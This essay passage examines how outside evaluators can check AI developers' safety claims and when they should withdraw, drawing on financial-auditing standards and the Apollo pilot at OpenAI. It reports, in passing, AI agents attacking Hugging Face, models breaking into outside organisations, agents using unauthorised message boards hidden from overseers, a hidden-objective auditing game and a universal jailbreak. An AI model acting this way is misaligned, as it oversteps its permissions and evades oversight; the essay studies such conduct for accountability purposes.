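The test works only if the developer has promised something specific. Altman's "employee-like access" is fairly easy to check, because it can be compared with the access employees actually have. OpenAI's November announcement, which ITPro quotes, offered "access to some of the same internal resources our researchers use", depending on "what each evaluation needs", so OpenAI could keep that promise by sharing almost anything.

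A developer can also pass by promising very little. OpenAI gave the Hugging Face investigators more days than it had planned, but most of the relevant transcripts were missing until the last visit.

Apollo Research and AVERI propose a better standard. Outside evaluators should get access equivalent to what the developer's own evaluators relied on, unless the developer can show that the outside evaluators don't need it. A developer can't weaken this standard with a vague announcement, but outside evaluators still have to find out what access the internal team used.

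### Letting the evaluator draw the sample

An evaluator who picks the records is harder to mislead than one who works through a folder the developer prepared. But the evaluator's choice offers little protection if the developer can predict it. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) recounts a Reuters investigation into scam advertisements. Japanese regulators looked for scams by searching Meta's public ad library for particular keywords and celebrities' names. Meta found out which searches they used, repeatedly ran the same ones and deleted the scams that came up, so the regulators got a false picture even though they had drawn their own sample.

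A developer may need to change only a few answers to mislead an auditor. Godinot and colleagues consider an auditor who checks whether a system treats two groups equally by sending it 400 questions, half about each group. The developer can hide a disparity of one percentage point by changing two answers.

The auditor can include trap questions, to which it already knows the system's true answer. If the developer falsifies *m* of *n* answers and cannot recognise the *k* traps, the chance of catching it is 1 − (1 − *m*/*n*)^*k*. With 20 traps and two false answers out of 400, the chance is only about 10%.

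Godinot and colleagues would therefore make the developer commit to answers for a much larger set of questions. The auditor then uses a cryptographic technique to collect some of the answers without revealing which. Because the developer doesn't know which ones were collected, it would have to falsify far more answers to deceive the auditor. If it falsified a tenth of them, the same 20 traps would catch it 88% of the time.

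An evaluator inside an AI company could do something similar with records. The developer would commit to a complete list of training runs or internal sessions before the evaluator picks from it at random. This would have prevented OpenAI's first selection of transcripts in August from shaping the findings. A developer could defeat this method by leaving items off the list. *Exposing the Illusion of Fairness* (2025) shows that an audited company can shape a whole dataset to look compliant, and examines which statistical tests detect this.

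### Checking the records for gaps

An evaluator with two records of the same events can check one against the other, which is how METR discovered the missing transcripts at OpenAI.

An evaluator who checks 100 random entries will almost certainly find a gap if a tenth of the records are missing, but has a 37% chance of finding none if only 1% are missing. That 1% could cover the incident the developer least wants anyone to see.

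The check also can't detect anything missing from both records. METR compared transcripts with the agents' message board, and OpenAI supplied both. The agents had also communicated in other places. OpenAI estimated that the board held at least 95% of the messages they had sent through the same software, which METR thought plausible but did not investigate carefully. Records held by a third party, such as a cloud provider or the company the agents attacked, would allow a stronger check because the developer can't edit them.

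### Confirming which model the evaluator tested

Charnock and colleagues point out that a developer may change a model considerably in the weeks before release, so the version that evaluators test may not be the one that customers get. An evaluator should therefore record the exact version, its safeguards and the tools it could use, and ask the developer to confirm in writing whether the released system is the same. These steps would have shown that METR's 2023 tests of GPT-4 did not use the released version.

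A dishonest developer could give a false confirmation. Researchers have developed statistical tests that compare a model's answers with those expected from the model the company claims to be running. *API-TAIL* (2026) tried one on versions of Qwen and Gemma, using 200 queries and a provider that secretly swapped in another model for 10% of its answers. The test detected the swaps between 33% and 100% of the time, depending on the model and the prompts. An evaluator of a closed model has no trusted copy for comparison, unlike with Qwen and Gemma, which anyone can download. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) adds that a provider can recognise well-known test questions and send them to the model it claims to be running.

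A developer with something to hide can leave its most worrying model, perhaps one that only its staff use, out of the evaluation's scope, so it may not need to swap models.

### Private interviews

The evaluator should choose whom to interview, speak to them without a manager present, and ask several people who have not seen the company's official answer the same question. Any disagreement between them is worth investigating, and if they all use the same phrases, someone may have prepared them.

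This test is probably the easiest to defeat. A developer can pick the interviewees, as OpenAI does for Apollo, or make private conversation difficult. In the pilot at OpenAI that began in July, both evaluators had an escort on site and worked on company devices that stayed on the premises, according to CNA. Even in private, fear of dismissal can keep staff quiet.

A report can at least state how many people the evaluator interviewed, who chose them and who else was in the room. Without those details, a statement such as "we spoke to staff" deserves little weight.

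### Known incidents and planted faults

An evaluator can take a known incident, identify the records that revealed it, and check whether the access on offer includes records of that kind. METR's ten days of API access to Claude Opus 5.5 would fail this test. Claude models had broken into outside organisations during Anthropic's own cybersecurity tests, and nobody could learn about that by querying a finished model.

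If Meinke described Apollo's access correctly, Apollo would have missed the Hugging Face attack, because it took place during an evaluation and not in training. Apollo might have found the unauthorised message boards that OpenAI's agents had been using in training since May, but only if it happened to have access to part of a run in which the agents used them.

Known incidents are an easy test for a developer to pass, because they have already been found and the developer can prepare by opening exactly the records that would have exposed them. Planted faults are a better test. Goyal and colleagues cite an "auditing game" in which teams tried to discover a model's hidden objective. A team with the model's weights and training data found it, but a team with only API access did not.

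One game with one hidden objective provides little evidence of how often either kind of access works. But researchers could repeat it with many different faults to estimate the detection rate that was assumed in the example of 1,000 evaluations. Somebody other than the developer should plant the faults, because a developer could choose ones that its evaluators were bound to find.

### Whether bad news changes anything

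An evaluation is ceremonial if the developer would have done the same whatever the evaluator found. The best evidence that an evaluation was not ceremonial is a change the developer had reason to avoid, such as a delayed release or a correction to its published claims. Anthropic's revision of its first risk report after METR's questions is a modest example.

The pilot at OpenAI is harder to judge because the evaluators had not verified the company's patches. It is also unclear whether OpenAI patched another flaw the evaluators found, which might have let its Codex agents get past security restrictions and act with their users' full permissions. OpenAI was already expanding the monitoring system during the pilot, so it might have made some of the fixes anyway.

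A developer can pass this test by publicising its fixes to small faults and leaving the large ones alone. It can also raise its score without fixing the problem. *Gaming the Metric, Not the Harm* (2026) models a platform that replaces harmful posts with equally harmful variants that score better in an audit. An evaluator should therefore check a repair with new test cases as well as the ones that exposed the fault.

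Developers have some reason to settle for appearances. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025) observes that regulation and public image both push companies to be fair, but that merely looking fair can satisfy either. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (2026) uses the term "audit washing" for audits that lend credibility to an inadequate system. It cites research finding that an audit under New York City's law on AI hiring tools could meet the legal requirements and still be an incomplete assessment of bias. So an evaluator who follows an agreed standard exactly may still be taking part in an evaluation done for show.

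### Staging or an innocent cause

Failing one of these tests does not show that a developer meant to mislead anyone. Poor records, security rules and haste can restrict access in much the same way as deliberate staging.

| Possible innocent cause | Evidence that it is the real reason | Evidence of staging |
|---|---|---|
| Poor records | The gaps affect flattering and unflattering events alike, and hamper the developer's own staff | The gaps cluster around embarrassing events, or appear after the evaluator asks |
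| Security rules | The rule is older than the evaluation and protects a specific secret | The developer wrote the rule for this evaluation, or relaxes it for friendlier outsiders |
| Haste | The developer rushed its own tests too, and claims little for the result | The records were ready but arrived on the last day, or the announcement claims far more than the time allowed |

Most of the evidence from METR's August investigation points to innocent causes. Many transcripts had small gaps, partly because the agents' software environments had reset, and there is no sign that these gaps favoured OpenAI. OpenAI says that its own researchers couldn't run the main model either, and that it filled the larger gap after METR pointed it out.

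In the LessWrong discussion *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning*, one commenter praised the investigators but argued that OpenAI had gained the good publicity of an independent investigation without the scrutiny. This criticism has some merit, since OpenAI was willing to let the investigators publish without the fuller set. But a company that only wanted publicity would have had little reason to invite them back twice.

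Meta's conduct in Japan looks quite different. The deletions followed the regulators' own searches, and neither poor records nor haste would explain that pattern.

An evaluator who is still unsure can tell the developer which records are missing and check for them at the next evaluation. An honest developer may well have bad records once. But poor record-keeping becomes a much less believable explanation if the same records are missing a year later, after the developer promised to keep them.

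Staging can cancel most of the benefit of broad access. Suppose again that 300 of 1,000 systems have a serious fault and that the evaluators' access would normally reveal 80% of these faults. This time, the developers already know about half of the faults and steer the evaluators away from all of those. The evaluators find 120 of the other 150, so 880 systems get clean reports. Of those reports, 180 (20%) are wrong, compared with 8% without staging.

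### What every report should disclose

Some researchers have proposed "audit cards", which would state what level and type of access an evaluator had. A card that covered the tests above would be short enough to print on the first page of a report:

- the models and versions that the evaluator tested, and whether the same versions are in use
- what access the developer promised, what it delivered and when
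- who chose the questions, records and interviewees, and roughly what share of the relevant records the evaluator saw
- how many people worked on the evaluation, for how many days, and who paid, including for computing
- which statements the evaluator took on the developer's word
- which serious faults this access could not have revealed, and how it performed on known or planted ones
- what the developer removed, and what the evaluator changed after the developer's comments
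- what the developer did about the findings, and whether anyone outside the company has checked

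## When taking part is justified and when to withdraw

An evaluator can fill in much of that list before signing a contract. If the answers are poor, it has to decide whether a poor evaluation is better than none.

Whether an evaluator should take part depends on what would happen if it refused. The developer might hire someone else, release its model without outside testing or, if it badly wants this evaluator, offer better terms.

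| Question | Reason to take part | Reason to stay out |
|---|---|---|
| What would the evaluator learn? | Things that an ordinary customer could never see | Little that it couldn't learn by testing the released model |
| Would the developer act on it? | The developer has changed its plans after outside findings before | The release date is fixed and nobody has the job of responding |
| How far would the public over-trust the result? | The evaluator can publish its limits and correct the developer's claims | The developer controls both the report and the announcement |
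| Who would take the evaluator's place? | A weaker firm that readers would trust just as much | An equally good evaluator, or one that nobody would believe |

The answers can conflict, as they did when the UK's AISI tested GPT-5.5 in spring 2026. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), AISI needed six hours of expert work to find a universal jailbreak, a general method for bypassing the model's safeguards. OpenAI said it had dealt with the problem and its own outside testers had confirmed this, but AISI could not properly test the final version. Taking part was worthwhile, because AISI found a serious flaw and OpenAI apparently acted on it. But AISI's involvement gave the public no good reason to think the released safeguards worked.

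The effect of an evaluator's refusal depends partly on who replaces it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a good evaluator would get three serious faults fixed and a weaker one would get two. If the good evaluator refuses and the weaker one steps in, one fewer fault gets fixed, rather than three fewer. The effect on the public depends on whether readers can tell the two evaluators apart. If they can't, they will be just as reassured by the weaker report, with less justification, and the refusal will have made things worse. If the good evaluator has publicly explained why it refused, readers may discount the replacement's report. A private refusal therefore achieves little beyond saving the evaluator's time.

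That time has some value, though. The six people METR has placed at Anthropic could be testing public models or building harder tasks instead.

### The rules for financial auditors

Financial auditors follow two international standards, ISA 210 and ISA 705, when deciding whether to take part or withdraw. Ireland's audit regulator, IAASA, has published editions of both with some Irish law added. IAASA's *International Standard on Auditing (Ireland) 210 (Revised May 2026)* (2026) covers the terms on which an auditor takes a job. The company's management must agree to provide all the relevant information it knows of, anything else the auditor asks for, and "unrestricted access" to the staff the auditor needs to question. If management wants to limit the audit so severely that the auditor expects to be unable to give an opinion, the auditor must not accept the work as an audit unless the law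 requires it.

ICAEW's *Agreeing the terms of audit engagements*, guidance from an English accountancy body, adds that the judgement is difficult when management agrees to its duties but past experience suggests that it is only paying lip service to them.

Sometimes a limit appears only after the audit has begun. Management might stop the auditor from watching staff count the stock in a warehouse, for example. IAASA's *International Standard on Auditing (Ireland) 705 (Revised May 2026)* (2026) then requires the auditor to:

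1. ask management to remove the limit
2. if management refuses, tell the board and look for other ways to get the evidence
3. if the evidence is still missing, judge how much difference it could make to the accounts
4. qualify its opinion if any undetected errors could be material (large enough to matter to readers) but not pervasive (affecting much of the accounts or readers' basic understanding of them)
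5. withdraw if the errors could be both material and pervasive, or disclaim an opinion if it can't practically or legally withdraw.

An auditor who gives a qualified opinion accepts the accounts "except for" the possible effects of the problem. The auditor can't write "subject to" instead, because that phrase is too weak under the standard. An auditor who disclaims an opinion must state that the company engaged it to audit the accounts, not that it audited them. The auditor also can't soften the disclaimer by approving one part of the accounts in the same report under the same accounting rules.

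An auditor who has almost finished may complete as much of the audit as it can, disclaim an opinion, explain what limited its work and then withdraw. Before withdrawing, it must tell the board about any errors it found that would have affected its opinion. Irish auditors generally have to give the regulator, IAASA, their reason for resigning within a month.

When a US public company's auditor resigns or is dismissed, Securities and Exchange Commission rules require the company to file a public notice within four business days. The notice must disclose any disagreements from roughly the previous two years about accounting, disclosure or the scope of the audit that were serious enough that the auditor would have mentioned them in its report if the company hadn't resolved them. The company must also ask the former auditor for a letter saying whether it agrees with this account, and file the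 letter so investors can read both versions.

### What AI evaluators lack

A financial auditor's refusal to give an opinion, called a disclaimer, matters because other people have to react to it. Many companies need an audit by law, and investors and lenders notice a disclaimer. The nearest equivalent in AI evaluation so far was when Apollo declined to assess Claude Opus 4.6, and Anthropic released the model anyway.

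A financial auditor who turns down a restricted job can also tell the client that the standard requires the refusal, and that any other auditor who follows it would have to refuse too. An AI evaluator that refuses is making its own decision, which the developer may resent, and a competitor is free to accept the job.

The standards depend on some agreement about what counts as an error. IAASA explains that an auditor's criteria should allow reasonably consistent judgements, and accounting rules more or less do this. Nobody has agreed on how much misaligned behaviour would be "material", so two AI evaluators missing the same records could reasonably disagree about whether to qualify their conclusion or decline to give one.

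AI evaluators also have no general right to speak to a developer's board, and no regulator has to receive their reasons for leaving. Politicians sometimes take an interest, as when Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) asked in a letter of 9 September whether OpenAI had denied METR and Redwood any information during the Hugging Face investigation, and why it had given them data from only a limited period. Courts may eventually get further, because a lawsuit can force a company to produce documents. ITPro reports that California sued OpenAI in November, and that the state's attorney general described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". But an evaluator can't count on someone suing at the right moment.

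### From objection to withdrawal

AI evaluators could adapt the auditors' procedure as follows:

1. Before signing, refuse terms that can't support the planned conclusion, or agree in writing to answer a smaller question.
2. If a limit appears later, object in writing. Name the missing records, models or interviews, the conclusion they affect, and a date for the reply.
3. If the objection fails, go to the board or whichever body supervises the managers who set the limit.
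4. Look for other evidence, such as tests of the released model or records that a third party holds.
5. State the limit publicly.
6. Qualify the conclusion, or decline to give one.
7. Suspend the work and ask the developer to stop citing it.
8. Withdraw, tell the board about any unresolved dangers, and publish the reasons.

AI evaluators object publicly earlier than financial auditors, who usually wait until their report, because an AI evaluator's report may be months away while the developer can start citing the evaluation on the day it is announced. A public objection can damage negotiations with the developer, so an evaluator should normally object privately first and give the developer a reasonable time to answer.

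Suspension has no clear equivalent in the two auditing standards. It is useful because it is reversible, and a developer may find it easier to restore access to an evaluator that has paused than to one that has denounced the company. But suspension can also suit the developer, because the evaluator loses working time. A six-week pause takes up more than a third of a four-month project.

### Reasons for leaving

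A ban on describing the limits of the work is probably the clearest reason for an evaluator to refuse or leave, because it stops the evaluator from publicly qualifying its conclusion, correcting a misleading announcement or explaining its departure. Accepting a ban seems reasonable as long as the developer doesn't publicise the evaluation either. Private work can still get flaws fixed, and companies often hire security firms on confidential terms, which needn't mislead anyone if the company doesn't advertise the results. Once the developer cites the evaluation, the evaluator needs to be free to respond. It should settle this before signing, because afterwards it may have no right to say why it left.

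Suppressed findings are harder to judge because some secrecy is legitimate. A developer has good reason to remove instructions for getting past a safeguard that it hasn't yet repaired. Removing evidence is less serious than removing a conclusion. In November, Anthropic withheld most of METR's best evidence about the speed of its research, but METR could still publish its estimate and disclose that evidence was missing. If Anthropic had blocked the estimate and published the rest, readers would have assumed METR had nothing worse to report. METR would then have had a strong case for leaving.

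Resignation doesn't make a suppressed finding public, however. The evaluator may well still be bound by confidentiality after the contract ends, and it loses the chance to press for a repair. If the flaw is dangerous and the developer is working on it, the evaluator may do better to stay until the repair is finished. In the meantime, it can refuse to put its name to any report that readers would take as complete.

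If a developer knowingly supplies false evidence, the evaluator has to doubt everything else the developer has told it. Similarly, under the auditing standard, restrictions imposed by management may change the auditor's view of the risk of fraud and of whether to continue at all (IAASA). But people also give false answers by mistake, as Anthropic did about its training in 2025, and a wrong accusation of deceit would badly damage both sides. It could also be perverse for an evaluator to leave just as it has discovered a deception. The evaluator should first withdraw any conclusion that relied on the false evidence and ask for a correction and an explanation. It should leave if senior managers knew the evidence was false, or if they refuse to correct the record.

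Retaliation against the evaluator's staff, or against employees who spoke to them, can be a reason to withdraw. It makes other employees less candid, and an evaluator that continues interviewing may expose them to the same treatment. But evaluators are badly placed to judge employment disputes. For example, nobody outside OpenAI has enough evidence to settle the argument over its dismissals. Withdrawing would also remove someone worried employees could talk to.

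An evaluator in this position could suspend its interviews, ask for written protection for anyone who talks to it, and tell readers to give less weight to what staff said. If the developer punished someone for a conversation it had authorised, the evaluator should withdraw, because it could no longer honestly promise protection to future interviewees.

Misuse of the evaluator's name is usually easier to fix. Anthropic's launch announcement for Claude Opus 5.5 named METR just before an alignment result that METR had not checked. A correction could fix this in a day, so withdrawing over one careless paragraph would be disproportionate. But the evaluator's reputation is a large part of what the developer gets from the arrangement, and repeated exaggeration can mislead far more people than a weak report that few read. The evaluator should ask for a correction, publish its own if necessary, and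 withdraw if the developer keeps making the same claim.

A financial auditor would turn down a job if its scope were too narrow to support any conclusion. This rule only partly applies to AI evaluators, because an auditor has to answer a fixed question about the accounts as a whole, while an evaluator can choose a smaller question. For example, an evaluator who studied one stage of training could find that it rewarded deception, which would be well worth knowing. The work becomes misleading if it is still presented as the larger assessment.

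If a client asks to replace an audit with something that offers less assurance, the auditor may agree only with a reasonable justification and new written terms. If the auditor can't agree to the change and the client won't let it continue the original audit, it must withdraw where the law allows (IAASA). An AI evaluator could likewise agree to do a smaller study if both sides describe it accurately, and withdraw if the developer insists on overstating it.

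### What leaving costs

The most obvious objection to withdrawing is that outsiders would know less. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* reports that when Apollo tested GPT-5.6 Sol, it compared the model with recent OpenAI models and pre-release checkpoints. Without continued access, Apollo could not make the same kind of comparison for the next model. Apollo has also worked with OpenAI to stress-test training methods meant to prevent scheming, and OpenAI might end that work too if Apollo withdrew from the current pilot.

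Withdrawing is a serious loss, but how serious depends on what the evaluator would have learned by staying. An evaluator that is learning almost nothing from a project loses little there by leaving. It could try to stay in the developer's other projects, though the developer might not allow this.

One objection to withdrawing is that a weaker evaluator would step in, and Volkswagen's later audit in Xinjiang gives this some support. The objection is strongest when the first evaluator leaves without explaining why in public. If it does explain, the replacement at least knows what to ask for, and readers know to check whether the replacement got it. But the replacement can ignore the warning, and many readers will never see it.

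Leaving might also make other developers less willing to invite evaluators in. METR had this worry when it wrote about the Hugging Face attack. The worry is reasonable, particularly if an evaluator leaves suddenly over a complaint it never raised in private. A developer that has seen the evaluator's conditions in advance, and intends to meet them, has less reason to be nervous. But if evaluators accept every restriction, other developers may learn that they don't have to offer much. It is unclear which effect is larger.

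### Shared minimum terms and exit rights

Several evaluators could reduce these drawbacks by agreeing in advance on minimum terms for working with a developer. If only one evaluator refuses, the developer can turn to another. If every credible evaluator would refuse, the developer has to improve its terms, use someone less credible or go without an evaluation. September's open letter from evaluators did not include such an agreement.

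Such an agreement would be fragile, because any member could gain unusual access by breaking it, and a large consulting firm might never join. It could also violate competition law, since an agreement among competitors to turn down a customer can be an illegal boycott. Evaluators would need legal advice first.

It would also be difficult to agree on a minimum level of access, since SecureBio and Apollo need very different things. Evaluators could more easily agree on a few rights that every job requires:

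- to describe the limits of the work at any time
- to publish conclusions without the developer's approval
- to correct public claims about the evaluation
- to leave and explain why.

These rights are a fairly small burden for an honest developer, which makes a joint refusal more believable. With a shared minimum, OpenAI could still have given its four assessors different models and records, but Transluce would not have had to accept a ban on publishing findings about internal models.

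Exit rights belong in the contract because both sides are most cooperative before anything has gone wrong. The contract could let the evaluator leave on short notice, publish its findings so far and speak to the board. The developer could promise not to cut off the evaluator's other work in response. It could also agree to announce the departure within four business days, as an American public company must when its auditor leaves, and to publish the evaluator's explanation alongside its own.

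A developer could still break the contract, and a small nonprofit might not be able to afford to sue. But outsiders can recognise a broken written promise more easily than a failure to meet an unwritten expectation.

### Apollo's position at OpenAI

OpenAI agreed that Apollo could explain the limits of its work, which is one of the most important rights an evaluator can have. The two sides disagree about what those limits are. Apollo's Alex Meinke says Apollo had access to one part of one model's training, while roon at OpenAI says it had access to a frontier model's full training run. Mark Chen of OpenAI says this was only the initial access.

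| | If Meinke is right | If OpenAI's staff are right |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable response in December | Object in writing, go to the board and tell the public | Continue, and put the next stage of access in writing |
| If nothing changes | Reduce the project to a study of one training stage, or withdraw | Publish what the evidence supports and give no conclusion about internal use |

If Meinke is right, Apollo has less than it needs to assess the four claims in its agreement. An auditor offered such narrow terms at the start would have had to refuse them, but Apollo had already signed, so its position is closer to that of an auditor whose client reduces the work halfway through. The comparison is imperfect because the November terms covered only "selected" models, and OpenAI could argue that it is applying those terms rather than changing them.

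Apollo could still study one stage of training. It plans two reports, according to its announcement as quoted by thezvi. One will cover training, and the other will cover evaluations, internal use and whether anyone could detect a model's reasoning about subversion. With so little access, Apollo should drop the second report or publish it mainly as a list of what it couldn't assess. It should also ask OpenAI to stop describing the project as an assessment of all four claims. If OpenAI refused, the project would give the public a false impression, and Apollo would have good reason to withdraw.

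If roon is right, Apollo has a much better case for staying, because very few outsiders have seen the full training history of a frontier model, though Apollo would still need records of internal use. If Chen is right that OpenAI always meant to provide more later, the main risk for Apollo is delay. Apollo could ask for a date and treat a missed date as a refusal.

None of the more serious reasons for leaving clearly applies to Apollo so far. There is no report that OpenAI has suppressed an Apollo finding, given it false evidence or forbidden it to describe its limits. The reason for the dismissals at OpenAI is still disputed. But if Apollo's access stays too narrow to support a conclusion, Apollo should say publicly that its pilot doesn't support OpenAI's argument against government-led oversight.

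If Apollo is going to leave because of the scope, it would do better to leave near the start of its four months, when its six researchers can still use most of that time elsewhere. Near the end, it would usually make more sense to finish, publish what the evidence supports and draw no other conclusions. UA.News noted in November that Apollo had not said when the four months would begin.

Apollo can take the next step without first settling the argument with Chen and roon. It could ask OpenAI to publish a list of the models, training stages, dates and types of record that the pilot covers, using code names where necessary. OpenAI has said, in a passage that thezvi quotes, that each assessment begins with the access "needed to conduct a rigorous assessment". If that description is accurate, the list would support it with little downside for OpenAI. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can report the refusal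 and publish its own description of what it received.
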